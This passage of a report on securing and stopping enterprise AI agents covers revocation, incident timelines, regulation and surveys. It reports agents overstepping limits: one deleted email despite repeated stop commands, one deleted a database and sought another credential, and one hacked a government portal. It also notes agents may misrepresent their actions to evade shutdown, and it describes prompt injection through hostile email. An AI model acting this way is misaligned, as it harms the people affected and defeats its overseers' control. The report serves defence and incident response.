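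The comparison used public tool lists that nobody had adapted to the tasks, so it doesn't show that short lists must fail. The agents came closest to their command-line results on the platform with only seven tools, because those tools could create, read, change and delete any kind of record. Tools that broad offer little protection. An accounts-payable agent does the same few jobs every day, so a company can write exactly the tools those jobs need. A programmer's agent has tasks too varied for this approach, so its permissions and sandbox have to provide most of the protection.

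Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. If this takes days, employees will be tempted to run the agent outside the sandbox. Auto mode is meant to reduce that temptation. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes, but these customers chose to use it, so it may not have caused the whole difference. In the experiment with testers, the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

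For most companies, narrow permissions and fixed rules on payments are probably the best place to start. They stop some harmful actions even if nobody notices the attack, and they seldom block legitimate invoices. Designs such as CaMeL make more sense where an agent reads a lot of text from strangers, can access something valuable, and follows steps that the company can specify in advance.

### Controls for chatbots, copilots and agents

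| Control | Chatbot | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool list | Unnecessary, as it has no tools in company systems | Useful for restricting what it can search | Essential |
| Narrow permissions | Unnecessary, as it has no account in company systems | Useful, especially for over-shared files | Essential |
| Rule check outside the model | Unnecessary for actions, as it takes none | Useful for labelled files, links and images | Essential for every call that sends or changes something |
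| Human approval | No separate step needed, as the employee does the work | Useful before anything leaves as a draft | Essential for serious actions, but ineffective if it covers everything |
| Sandbox | Unnecessary unless it runs code | Useful, and essential if it runs code | Essential |
| Record and reversal | Unnecessary for company data, which it can't change | Useful for showing what it read | Essential, with copies the agent can't delete |

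The columns describe what a system can do, regardless of its name, so a chatbot that can issue refunds needs the agent's controls for those refunds. Human approval has limits for copilots too. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the data left before the employee could review anything.

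## Stopping an agent

Narrow permissions and rule checks limit the damage an agent can do, but some harmful actions will get past them, and then someone has to switch the agent off. Switching off a chatbot or copilot usually takes one step. An agent works across several systems, so it can continue in one after someone has stopped it in another.

### What "off" means

An employee can end a chatbot session by closing the window. To stop everyone from using the chatbot, the company cancels the accounts or blocks the provider's address on the company network.

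An administrator stops a copilot by removing its licence or cutting its connection to email and files. If the company suspects a flaw like EchoLeak, cutting the connection is often enough, and employees can still use the assistant on text they paste in. Existing drafts remain but have no effect until an employee sends them.

An agent can leave much more behind. The table shows what might remain after an operator has ended the accounts-payable agent's main program.

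| What remains | What can still happen | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | The bank sends payments that the agent queued that morning | Hold or cancel the queue |
| Schedules and triggers | The next supplier email starts a new run | Disable them |
| Sub-agents | A helper that the agent started keeps writing to suppliers | Find and halt each one |
| Valid tokens | A script, a second copy of the agent or a thief uses its access | Revoke them at every system that accepts them |
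| Half-finished transactions | One system has the new bank details and another has the old ones | Complete or reverse them |

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see these sub-agents or the secondary tasks that an agent begins by itself. A company that doesn't know how many sub-agents are running can't be sure that it has stopped them all.

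### Seven steps in order

Suppose a hostile email makes the accounts-payable agent overwrite one supplier's bank details after another. A full stop would go like this:

1. **Detect.** The accounting system raises an alert because an account that normally changes three supplier records a day is changing 30 a minute.
2. **Decide.** The person on duty judges whether this is an attack, a fault or a planned clean-up that nobody announced.
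3. **Halt the process.** An operator ends the program on its machine, or in the provider's console if the provider hosts it. If a copy of the agent's memory and logs takes only seconds, the operator saves one first, since a restart may erase evidence.
4. **Revoke the credentials.** An administrator cancels the agent's tokens, keys and delegated permissions.
5. **Cancel queued work.** The finance team holds the payment run, and the operator disables the email trigger and any schedules.
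6. **Stop the sub-agents.** The operator looks for other programs that this run started and repeats steps 3 to 5 for each.
7. **Repair the effects.** The company restores the bank details, contacts the suppliers and tries to recover any money.

A good reason to halt the process before revoking its credentials is that an agent might find another credential if it loses access in the middle of a task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found another credential after one didn't work. But if halting the process takes more than a minute or so, the administrator shouldn't wait to revoke the credentials. Two people can also do both steps at once.

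Sub-agents may have their own tokens, so revoking the main agent's token may not affect them. Finding everything that belongs to a run is easier if the company gives each run a task number and attaches it to every process, token and queued job. An operator can then cancel everything labeled with that number.

After an agent is told to stop, somebody has to check that it has, and the agent's own answer is poor evidence. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, and recommend comparing its reports with independent logs. The most useful logs are those of the accounting system and the mail server, which would show any further calls from the agent.

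### The OpenClaw inbox

Typing "stop", which many people would try first, failed for Summer Yue in February 2026. Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems act as people intend, had connected OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that this setup had worked well on a small test inbox.

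Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffolding shortens a long record to fit the model's input. This dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent started to clear out the inbox. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept running commands, with a comment in the code about looping until everything old was gone.

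Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent, and ended all its processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It is unclear how much mail she lost. She wrote that the agent had been deleting her emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

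Compaction explains why the agent began without asking, but not why it continued after four new messages. The model may not have received them in time, because it gets new text only when the scaffolding assembles its next input, and a script running in a loop can delete hundreds of emails before then. Or it may have received the messages and continued anyway, since a typed request to stop, like a rule in the prompt, doesn't force the model to comply.

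Typed instructions to stop are even less dependable in a company. An attacker may inject text that instructs the model to ignore later requests to stop. The main agent may stop while its sub-agents, which never receive the message, keep working. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so an agent should not have access to the controls used to stop it.

A stop command can work if the scaffolding intercepts it before it reaches the model, and then ends the process itself. Stopping the agent then doesn't depend on how the model interprets the wording. The command also has to work from wherever people use the agent. Yue could give her agent tasks from her phone, but she had to go to the computer to stop it.

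Afterwards, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise has no effect on the next session unless the scaffolding saves it and adds it to later inputs. Even then, it would only be another rule in the prompt, which the next compaction could remove.

### How many changes a delay allows

The delay before an agent loses its access can matter more than the original mistake. In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 30 changes a minute. The company needs 10 minutes to detect the problem and 5 to decide, and the agent's access token stays valid for another 60. If nobody can reach the process itself, the number of changes is

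30 × (10 + 5 + 60) = 2,250

If the receiving system checks at every call whether somebody has revoked the token, access ends as soon as the company decides:

30 × (10 + 5) = 450

Immediately halting an agent's process has the same effect as revoking its token, provided no other program has the token. Revocation matters most when a provider hosts the agent, when sub-agents share its token, or when a thief has copied the token. The table lists other arrangements.

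| Arrangement | Minutes of access | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Token valid for another 60 minutes, no revocation check | 75 | 2,250 |
| Token valid for at most 5 more minutes, renewal blocked | Up to 20 | Up to 600 |
| Revocation message that arrives after one minute | 16 | 480 |
| Revocation check at every call | 15 | 450 |
| Automatic pause one minute after the problem starts | 1 | 30 |

Once revocation takes effect immediately, the remaining delay comes only from people. The agent makes 300 of the 450 changes before anyone notices and the other 150 while somebody decides what to do. An automatic pause can reduce both numbers, which better token technology can't do.

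A rate limit helps in every row of the table. At two changes a minute, an agent can make only 150 changes before it is stopped, even under the slowest arrangement. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. An agent that normally changes three supplier records a day doesn't need to be able to change 30 a minute.

### Why a cancelled token may still work

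Many access tokens are self-contained. The authorisation server writes into the token who may do what and until when, and signs it. The receiving system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server again. This is fast and works even when the server is down, but if somebody cancels the token, the receiving system isn't notified and accepts it until it expires.

Short access token lifetimes limit this problem. If a token lasts five minutes, the agent has to keep requesting new ones, and an administrator can refuse the next request. Agents often make these requests with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential used only to obtain new access tokens. If the administrator waits for the access token to expire but doesn't revoke the refresh token, the agent can get a new access token and keep working.

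RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A "revoke" button may therefore stop an agent from getting new access tokens while its current one keeps working. Before buying an agent platform, a company can ask the vendor how long a revoked agent can still write to each connected system, and test the answer.

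The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to replace permanent keys with credentials that expire when a job is complete. The agencies also want agents to obtain credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. A forgotten copy of a short-lived credential soon becomes useless, but every agent depends on the server that issues the credentials. If credentials last five minutes, a server failure could halt all the company's agents within five minutes.

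For faster revocation, the receiving system can check with the authorisation server on each call that the token is still active. This makes every call slower and adds the same dependence on a central server. A company could reserve live checks for calls that change something. Looking up a purchase order might need only a five-minute token, while changing bank details would need a live check. The receiving system must not store the result, because reusing an approval for ten minutes would let a revoked agent make up to 300 more changes at the speed in the example.

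A third way is to use shared security signals, where the receiving system gets a message when something has changed instead of checking at every call. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has published a Shared Signals Framework for this and a set of event types called the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. When an administrator ends an agent's session, the identity service sends a signed message to every subscribed system, and each system then rejects the agent's tokens.

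This works only with systems that subscribe to the messages and act on them. If an old accounting program does neither, an administrator has to disable the agent's account there by hand. The standard event types mostly concern sessions, credentials and devices, and many products apply them to human users first. A company should therefore test whether a signal about an agent's identity has any effect. It also needs a list of every system where the agent has an account, which an agent registry can provide.

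### The Medicare portal and the delay before anyone knew

Detection will probably take longer than ten minutes. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government website in Australia, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice.

The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research spending on medicines. When it couldn't get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Without an account or password, it made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file.

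Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, puts it in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
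| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
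| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told the agency 29 days later, and that delay made up more than a third of the time between the access and the notice. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where no one read it for almost 36 hours.

In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. The government wasn't fast either, taking nine days to get the news from that inbox to his office.

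The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. A faster alarm might not have prevented the access, which seems to have ended within about an hour. But the vulnerability was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it. An early warning would have let the agency close it in June.

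OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, has since told a parliamentary committee that the company monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he credited this monitoring with getting a warning to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access. That would be much faster than 83 days, but it is the company's own account of a single case.

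OpenAI was also slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Because the agents ran under OpenAI's control, Hugging Face and Services Australia could not have halted them and could only close off their own systems.

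After the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and a way to interrupt or halt agents. It reported that the models had reached the internet partly through a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's systems. A company that relies on a closed network to contain an agent should therefore have an alarm for traffic leaving that network.

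Companies that buy agents need to hear from the provider quickly too. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australian law left such notifications to OpenAI's discretion at the time of the Medicare case. The government announced in November that it would make reporting mandatory, with legislation to follow in 2027. The review behind that announcement recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty yet. In the meantime, a customer can put a notification deadline in the contract and name a contact who is reachable at night.

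### What a stop costs and who may order it

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. A database can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but this protection seldom extends across separate systems. If an operator halts the accounts-payable agent after it marks an invoice as paid but before it sends the payment order, the supplier gets no money and the records show nothing wrong. If the agent has sent the order but not yet marked the invoice as paid, it may pay again after a restart. A unique reference for each payment prevents the second payment if the bank or the accounting system rejects duplicate references.

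A gentler stop lets the current tool call finish and blocks any new ones. This suits a half-complete payment. It would have been the wrong choice for Yue if the current call was running a script that deleted emails in a loop. A company therefore needs both a gentle stop and an immediate one, and the people on duty need to know which to use for each tool.

Stopping an agent may disrupt other work that depends on it. If an accounts-payable agent is stopped, the company may pay late and suppliers may stop deliveries. Other agents may wait for its results or continue with old ones. The Five Eyes agencies recommend designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail. For example, the accounts-payable agent could lose the right to change records or queue payments but continue to match invoices with purchase orders. A clerk could then pay urgent invoices by hand.

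People hesitate to stop a useful system because of an alarm that may be false. A rough calculation can help. If an hour without the agent costs 2,000 euros, and each wrong change costs 20 euros to repair, an agent that makes 30 wrong changes a minute causes 36,000 euros of damage in an hour. Stopping it is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

2,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 5.6%

With these invented figures, the person on duty should stop the agent even if 17 out of 18 such alarms are false. The result would be different for an agent that answers emergency calls, because people could die during an hour's interruption.

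It makes sense to let the person on duty pause any agent without asking first, but to require the agent's owner to approve the restart. An unnecessary pause is usually easier to reverse than an hour of wrong changes. If a provider hosts the agent, the company has to know which parts of stopping it the company can do alone. It can normally revoke the agent's access to its own systems, but it may need the provider to end the process.

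The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and monitoring that can trigger a pause. An attacker could exploit these measures by sending strange invoices to an agent that handles payments until it stops, which would block the company's payments. Automatic measures therefore work best when they remove only the agent's permission to make changes and leave a complete shutdown to a person.

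### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act will require that the people who oversee the system can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the button ends an agent's program but leaves a queue of false payments, the result is hardly safe. The provision doesn't mention queues, tokens or sub-agents, so providers have to work out for themselves what a safe state means for an agent.

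The requirement covers only high-risk systems, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists areas where systems may be high-risk, including recruitment, creditworthiness, education and critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that not every system in these areas is high-risk.

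The Act classifies AI systems by their use and by the danger they pose to people's health, safety and rights. It would probably require a stop function for an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not for one that pays suppliers or for the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. A company may still need a stop procedure for an exempt agent.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The EU moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The text of the amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers comply.

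Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it for years without the law requiring it to have a stop button. But agents often receive new models and tools, and it is not obvious which of these updates would count as a significant design change.

Article 14 mainly concerns how providers build a system. Under Article 26, the company using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule is sensible for any agent, because a stop button is of little use at the weekend if the only employee allowed to press it works Monday to Friday.

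### Repair and restart

Repair starts with a complete list of what the agent changed, taken from the logs of the systems it worked on. If an employee needs two minutes to check each change, checking the 2,250 changes in the example takes 75 hours, and checking the 450 takes 15. The company should begin with whatever will cause more harm if left alone. For the accounts-payable agent, that means first stopping the next payment run, then correcting the bank details, and then dealing with less urgent records.

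Restoring yesterday's backup removes the agent's changes but also erases the correct changes employees have made since. If the system saved the old value before each change, the company can reverse only the agent's work. An employee still has to check any records that someone edited after the agent did. For example, if the agent entered a wrong account number and a clerk then corrected it, an automatic reversal would replace the correction with outdated details.

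The company can't reverse some effects by itself, such as a completed payment, an emailed contract or the stranger's cancelled place on the gym's waiting list. It has to quickly tell the people affected, so a supplier can watch for fraud or a customer can change a password.

Before restarting the agent, the company has to find and remove the cause. The hostile email may still be in the inbox, where the agent would read it again on its first run. The attacker's instruction may also remain in a note in the agent's memory or in an add-on. The Five Eyes agencies recommend being able to restore an earlier version of the agent that is known to behave well, and reducing the agent's access and autonomy after failures. A restored copy needs new credentials, because somebody may have copied the old ones.

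Companies can easily overlook the backlog when they restart an agent. If the agent was off for three days, hundreds of invoices may be waiting, and it would process them all at once with a fix that nobody has tested at that volume. It is safer to have the agent process ten invoices while a clerk checks each result, then a hundred, and to limit how fast it can make changes throughout.

A company can rehearse the whole procedure, without warning the staff on duty, by running a harmless agent that adds a line to a test file every minute. An observer notes when the staff detect the agent, when they decide to stop it and when the last line appears. The company can then use these times in the formula instead of 10, 5 and 60. Checking the file again the next morning will show whether a forgotten schedule started the agent overnight.

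## How prepared companies are, and whether agents need a new kind of security

Large companies increasingly run agents, and only companies that run them need to rehearse stopping one. It is fairly easy to estimate how many large companies run agents, but much harder to find out how many could limit or stop them if something went wrong.

### How far companies have moved beyond chatbots

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI at their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and carry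 out several steps of a workflow, which is close to the definition used here.

The 40% is a share of respondents, not of companies, and some respondents may work for the same company. About 600 respondents came from large organisations, which gives a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because McKinsey weighted the answers by country. The 13-point increase is therefore probably real.

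Chatbots are still more widespread than agents. Across organisations of all sizes, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents and a similar share for coding agents, which McKinsey counts separately. The shares for agents are smaller within individual functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing. Many companies with agents probably run them in only a few departments.

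*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares other measures of AI use, which give very different results. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular AI use in at least one function. Ramp, a spending platform, found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. But in a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey covering the period up to 3 May, only 19.8% of businesses had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. Agents are a kind of AI, so at most about a fifth of US businesses used one in those two weeks, unless respondents overlooked AI inside other software.

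### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

Companies that buy agents depend partly on what the vendor has built in and is willing to describe. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 products. From 95 candidates, they kept those that could pursue a goal with little supervision, choose their own tools, change things on a computer and adapt to new tasks. Each product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or otherwise significant developer. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming and suited to general tasks, which would exclude an agent sold only for accounts payable.

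The final list has 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields from websites, manuals, demonstrations and published papers. They did not test how the agents behaved. The table shows what they had found by 31 December 2025.

| Finding | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
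| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |

The figures are based on public documentation, so a product may have a sandbox that its maker never mentions. An outside firm has tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, but HubSpot publishes neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

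Business platforms had no information for 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat applications. The products that companies connect most closely to their own systems therefore had the least public safety information. Only four products had a system card specific to the agent. Some vendors may show test reports to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Buyers should ask for these reports, and ask whether the tests covered the complete agent or only the underlying model.

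Four products had no documented stop option although they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The last three can start after an event such as a change in a database, with nobody present. Customers can probably still stop these agents by revoking the agents' credentials, but they have to work out how to do it without instructions. Some business platforms only let customers stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. A company with a faulty invoice agent might then have to stop its customer-support agent too.

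The index is almost a year old, and some developers have published more since, including the injection tests of mid-2026. It is still a useful list of questions for vendors, but a company should check a product's current documentation before ruling it out because of the index.

### What the breach surveys measure

Information about the companies comes mostly from firms that sell security products or services. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed a study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. CIO Dive cites a survey by the identity-management company Okta. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the telecommunications company's annual breach report, and Verdict describes the report's sample.

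| | IBM | Okta | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 | Executives; CIO Dive gives no number | 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, for the report as a whole |
| What the figure covers | A breach targeting AI models or applications | An AI-related security incident or a close call in the last year | Employees' use of AI tools that the employer has not approved |
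| Result | More than 20% | More than half | 45%, triple the earlier level |
| What the sponsor sells | Data security and identity software | Identity management | Network and security services |

Okta's figure is the least informative because it combines incidents with close calls, and "AI-related" could mean anything from a pasted document to a hijacked agent. Verizon's figure measures behaviour rather than harm, and presumably doesn't come from the 31,000 incidents. It includes tools employees choose themselves, so it probably reflects chatbots in personal accounts more than agents with access to business systems.

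IBM's survey has a clearer sample, but every organisation in it had suffered a breach, so the 20% doesn't apply to companies in general. That figure is also separate from IBM's headline finding that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". The headline refers to breaches where the attackers used AI, mainly for deepfakes and malware, and the companies they attacked may have had no AI systems.

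In the previous year's study, IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications. The increase to 20% is large, but the share of large-company respondents who reported scaling agents grew by a similar proportion, from 27% to 40%. Breaches may have become more common simply because companies had more AI systems to attack.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. This sounds decisive, but many organisations without such a breach lacked them as well, since only 40% of the whole sample reported using access controls on AI models and data. If the two answers are comparable, and one in five organisations had an AI-related breach, the rates are

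without access controls: (0.20 × 0.92) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 31%

with access controls: (0.20 × 0.08) ÷ 0.40 = 4%

By this calculation, organisations without the controls had AI-related breaches almost eight times as often. The real difference is probably smaller. The two questions may have used different wording, and a company that has just had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". IBM also sells such controls. Even a much smaller difference would be a good reason to restrict access.

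Surveys can also measure preparation directly by asking, for example, whether a company has a list of its agents, an owner for each one and a tested way to stop it. IBM comes closest, finding that fewer than half of organisations actively secure "non-human identities", which include ordinary service accounts and scripts as well as agents. In McKinsey's survey, organisations that reported the greatest financial benefit from AI were much more likely to be working to mitigate AI-driven attacks and unauthorised or unintended actions. But that group had only 92 respondents, and "working to mitigate" a risk may mean anything from planning a meeting to having a finished control.

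Responsibility for agents can be unclear even when a company knows about them. Aunshul Rege of Temple University told CIO Dive that human resources, finance and legal teams may each adopt their own AI, and that security teams can't govern all these decisions alone. She sees a shift towards shared responsibility. Sharing responsibility works only if a specific person has the authority to stop each agent.

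### Comparing incidents by type of system

None of these figures shows whether agents cause more incidents than chatbots or copilots. IBM's announcement groups all AI models and applications together. Cyera's collection of cases covers only agents, so it can't be used to compare them with chatbots. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 products, but more researchers look for flaws in popular products.

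Even a dataset that sorted incidents by type of AI system would need to include how many companies use each type. Suppose that 470 of 1,000 companies use chatbots widely and 200 use agents, roughly in line with McKinsey's shares. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 47 companies report a chatbot incident in one year and 40 report an agent incident. Chatbots have more incidents, but the rate is 10% among companies that use them widely, compared with 20% among companies that use agents. A real comparison would also have to consider severity, since a false refund promise and a deleted database would each count as one incident.

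Sorting incidents by product name would introduce another error. EchoLeak, for example, might be counted as an attack on an agent, although it affected a copilot. A company can avoid this problem in its own records by noting what the system could read, whose account it used, what it did without approval and how long it took to stop. Those facts stay comparable when a vendor renames the product or adds a feature.

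For now, controlled tests and individual cases offer the best comparisons. OpenAI's tests of direct and indirect prompt injection, for example, show how a weakness changes with the way a system is used, but they don't measure how often companies suffer losses.

### Two positions on agent security

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise companies to secure agents within their existing security programmes rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The agencies recommend applying established practices to agents, such as several layers of defence, access management, continuous monitoring and incident response. They also warn that an agent's autonomy and complexity can amplify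 conventional risks.

Two of the papers discussed earlier start from the difference between producing text and taking action. Fokou writes that a chatbot's worst failure is harmful or misleading content, while an agent's can be stolen credentials or destroyed data, a distinction "not one of degree but of kind". He assumes an attacker may control the model at any time, and concludes that the part of the system that reasons must not be able to carry out actions itself.

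Tallam argues that companies built their security around boundaries, such as the edge of a network or the point where a file leaves the company. An agent can do harm through a series of permitted steps without crossing any of these boundaries improperly. Tallam concludes that companies now have to govern "action taken under delegated authority" rather than "data crossing a boundary". According to Tallam, existing policy software can't govern such action because it judges each request without regard to the plan or the chain of agents behind it. It also has no built-in way to specify that a second agent should have the first agent's rights minus a few.

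These positions are closer than they sound. Tallam doesn't claim to offer new security principles and applies Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list, which includes least privilege and checking every access. Fokou draws on the same two researchers and on privilege separation, which the remote-login program OpenSSH has long used so that an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't gain the rights of another. The agencies concede that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

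Much of the dispute arises because the two sides mean different things by "existing security". The agencies mean principles and processes, which a company can extend to a new kind of software. Tallam means the authorisation products that companies have installed. The principles may well be sufficient even if the products aren't. Rules that depend on earlier events, for instance, are an old idea. Banks have long barred employees who have seen one client's confidential plans from advising a competitor, even if the banks' software can't enforce such a rule on an agent.

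### Where the positions differ in practice

One practical difference is whether checking each request separately is enough. The agencies recommend such checks, while Tallam would also record the session and everyone in the chain of delegation, and check the agent's plan before the first step. The test version of Tallam's policy engine decides within a few microseconds, but every connected system also has to supply the necessary information and enforce the decision.

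The agencies and Tallam also differ on which tasks to give agents today. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Tallam's architecture is meant for agents that change a company's main business records, with examples from financial services and healthcare. A company that strictly follows the agencies' advice has less need for this architecture, because it wouldn't give agents such tasks.

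The cases described earlier give some indication of how far established controls go.

| Case | Established control that would have helped | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift thefts | Tokens with narrow rights that work only from known addresses | Little that is specific to AI |
| PocketOS deletion | A token limited to web domains, and a recent backup elsewhere | The agent may still look for other credentials |
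| ServiceNow flaw | A second check before linking a caller to an employee's account | The example agent still has too many rights |
| EchoLeak | Closing access to over-shared files | An outsider's email can still affect what the copilot does with files the employee needs |
| Raw invoice rows sent to an auditor (experiment) | A list of approved recipients, which the request would have passed | Nothing connects the file's contents with the user's restriction |

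Only the Drift and PocketOS cases are known to have harmed companies, and established controls would have prevented or greatly limited the harm in both. In IBM's survey, the most common causes of AI-related breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). In Verizon's report, 31% of all breaches began with a software flaw. These findings support the agencies' advice to start with ordinary security work.

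But breach statistics may be slow to show new kinds of attack. IBM's data end in February 2026, and Verizon (2026) uses data from 2025, when fewer companies had agents in regular use. Investigators also find a misconfigured cloud service more easily than a harmful sequence of permitted actions, which may look like normal work in the logs. In IBM's study, prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of AI incident, with an average loss of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But the study included perhaps 120 AI-related breaches, so the average for one kind of attack may depend on a few cases.

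The evidence for the newer designs comes mainly from the small experiments described earlier. The monitor by Hossain and colleagues is the best evidence that checking a sequence of actions can stop harm that separate checks miss. A more convincing test would give two groups of agents the same tasks and attacks. Both groups would have narrow permissions and fixed rules for each request, but only one would also have rules for the whole session. Comparing their harmful actions and completed tasks would show what effect the session rules have.

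Until someone runs such a test, most companies should probably put agents under the same access reviews, incident plans and software registers as their other systems, and add session rules only for particular agents. The accounts-payable agent, for example, might need a rule about what it may send after reading a contract, but not if the company removes its access to contracts.
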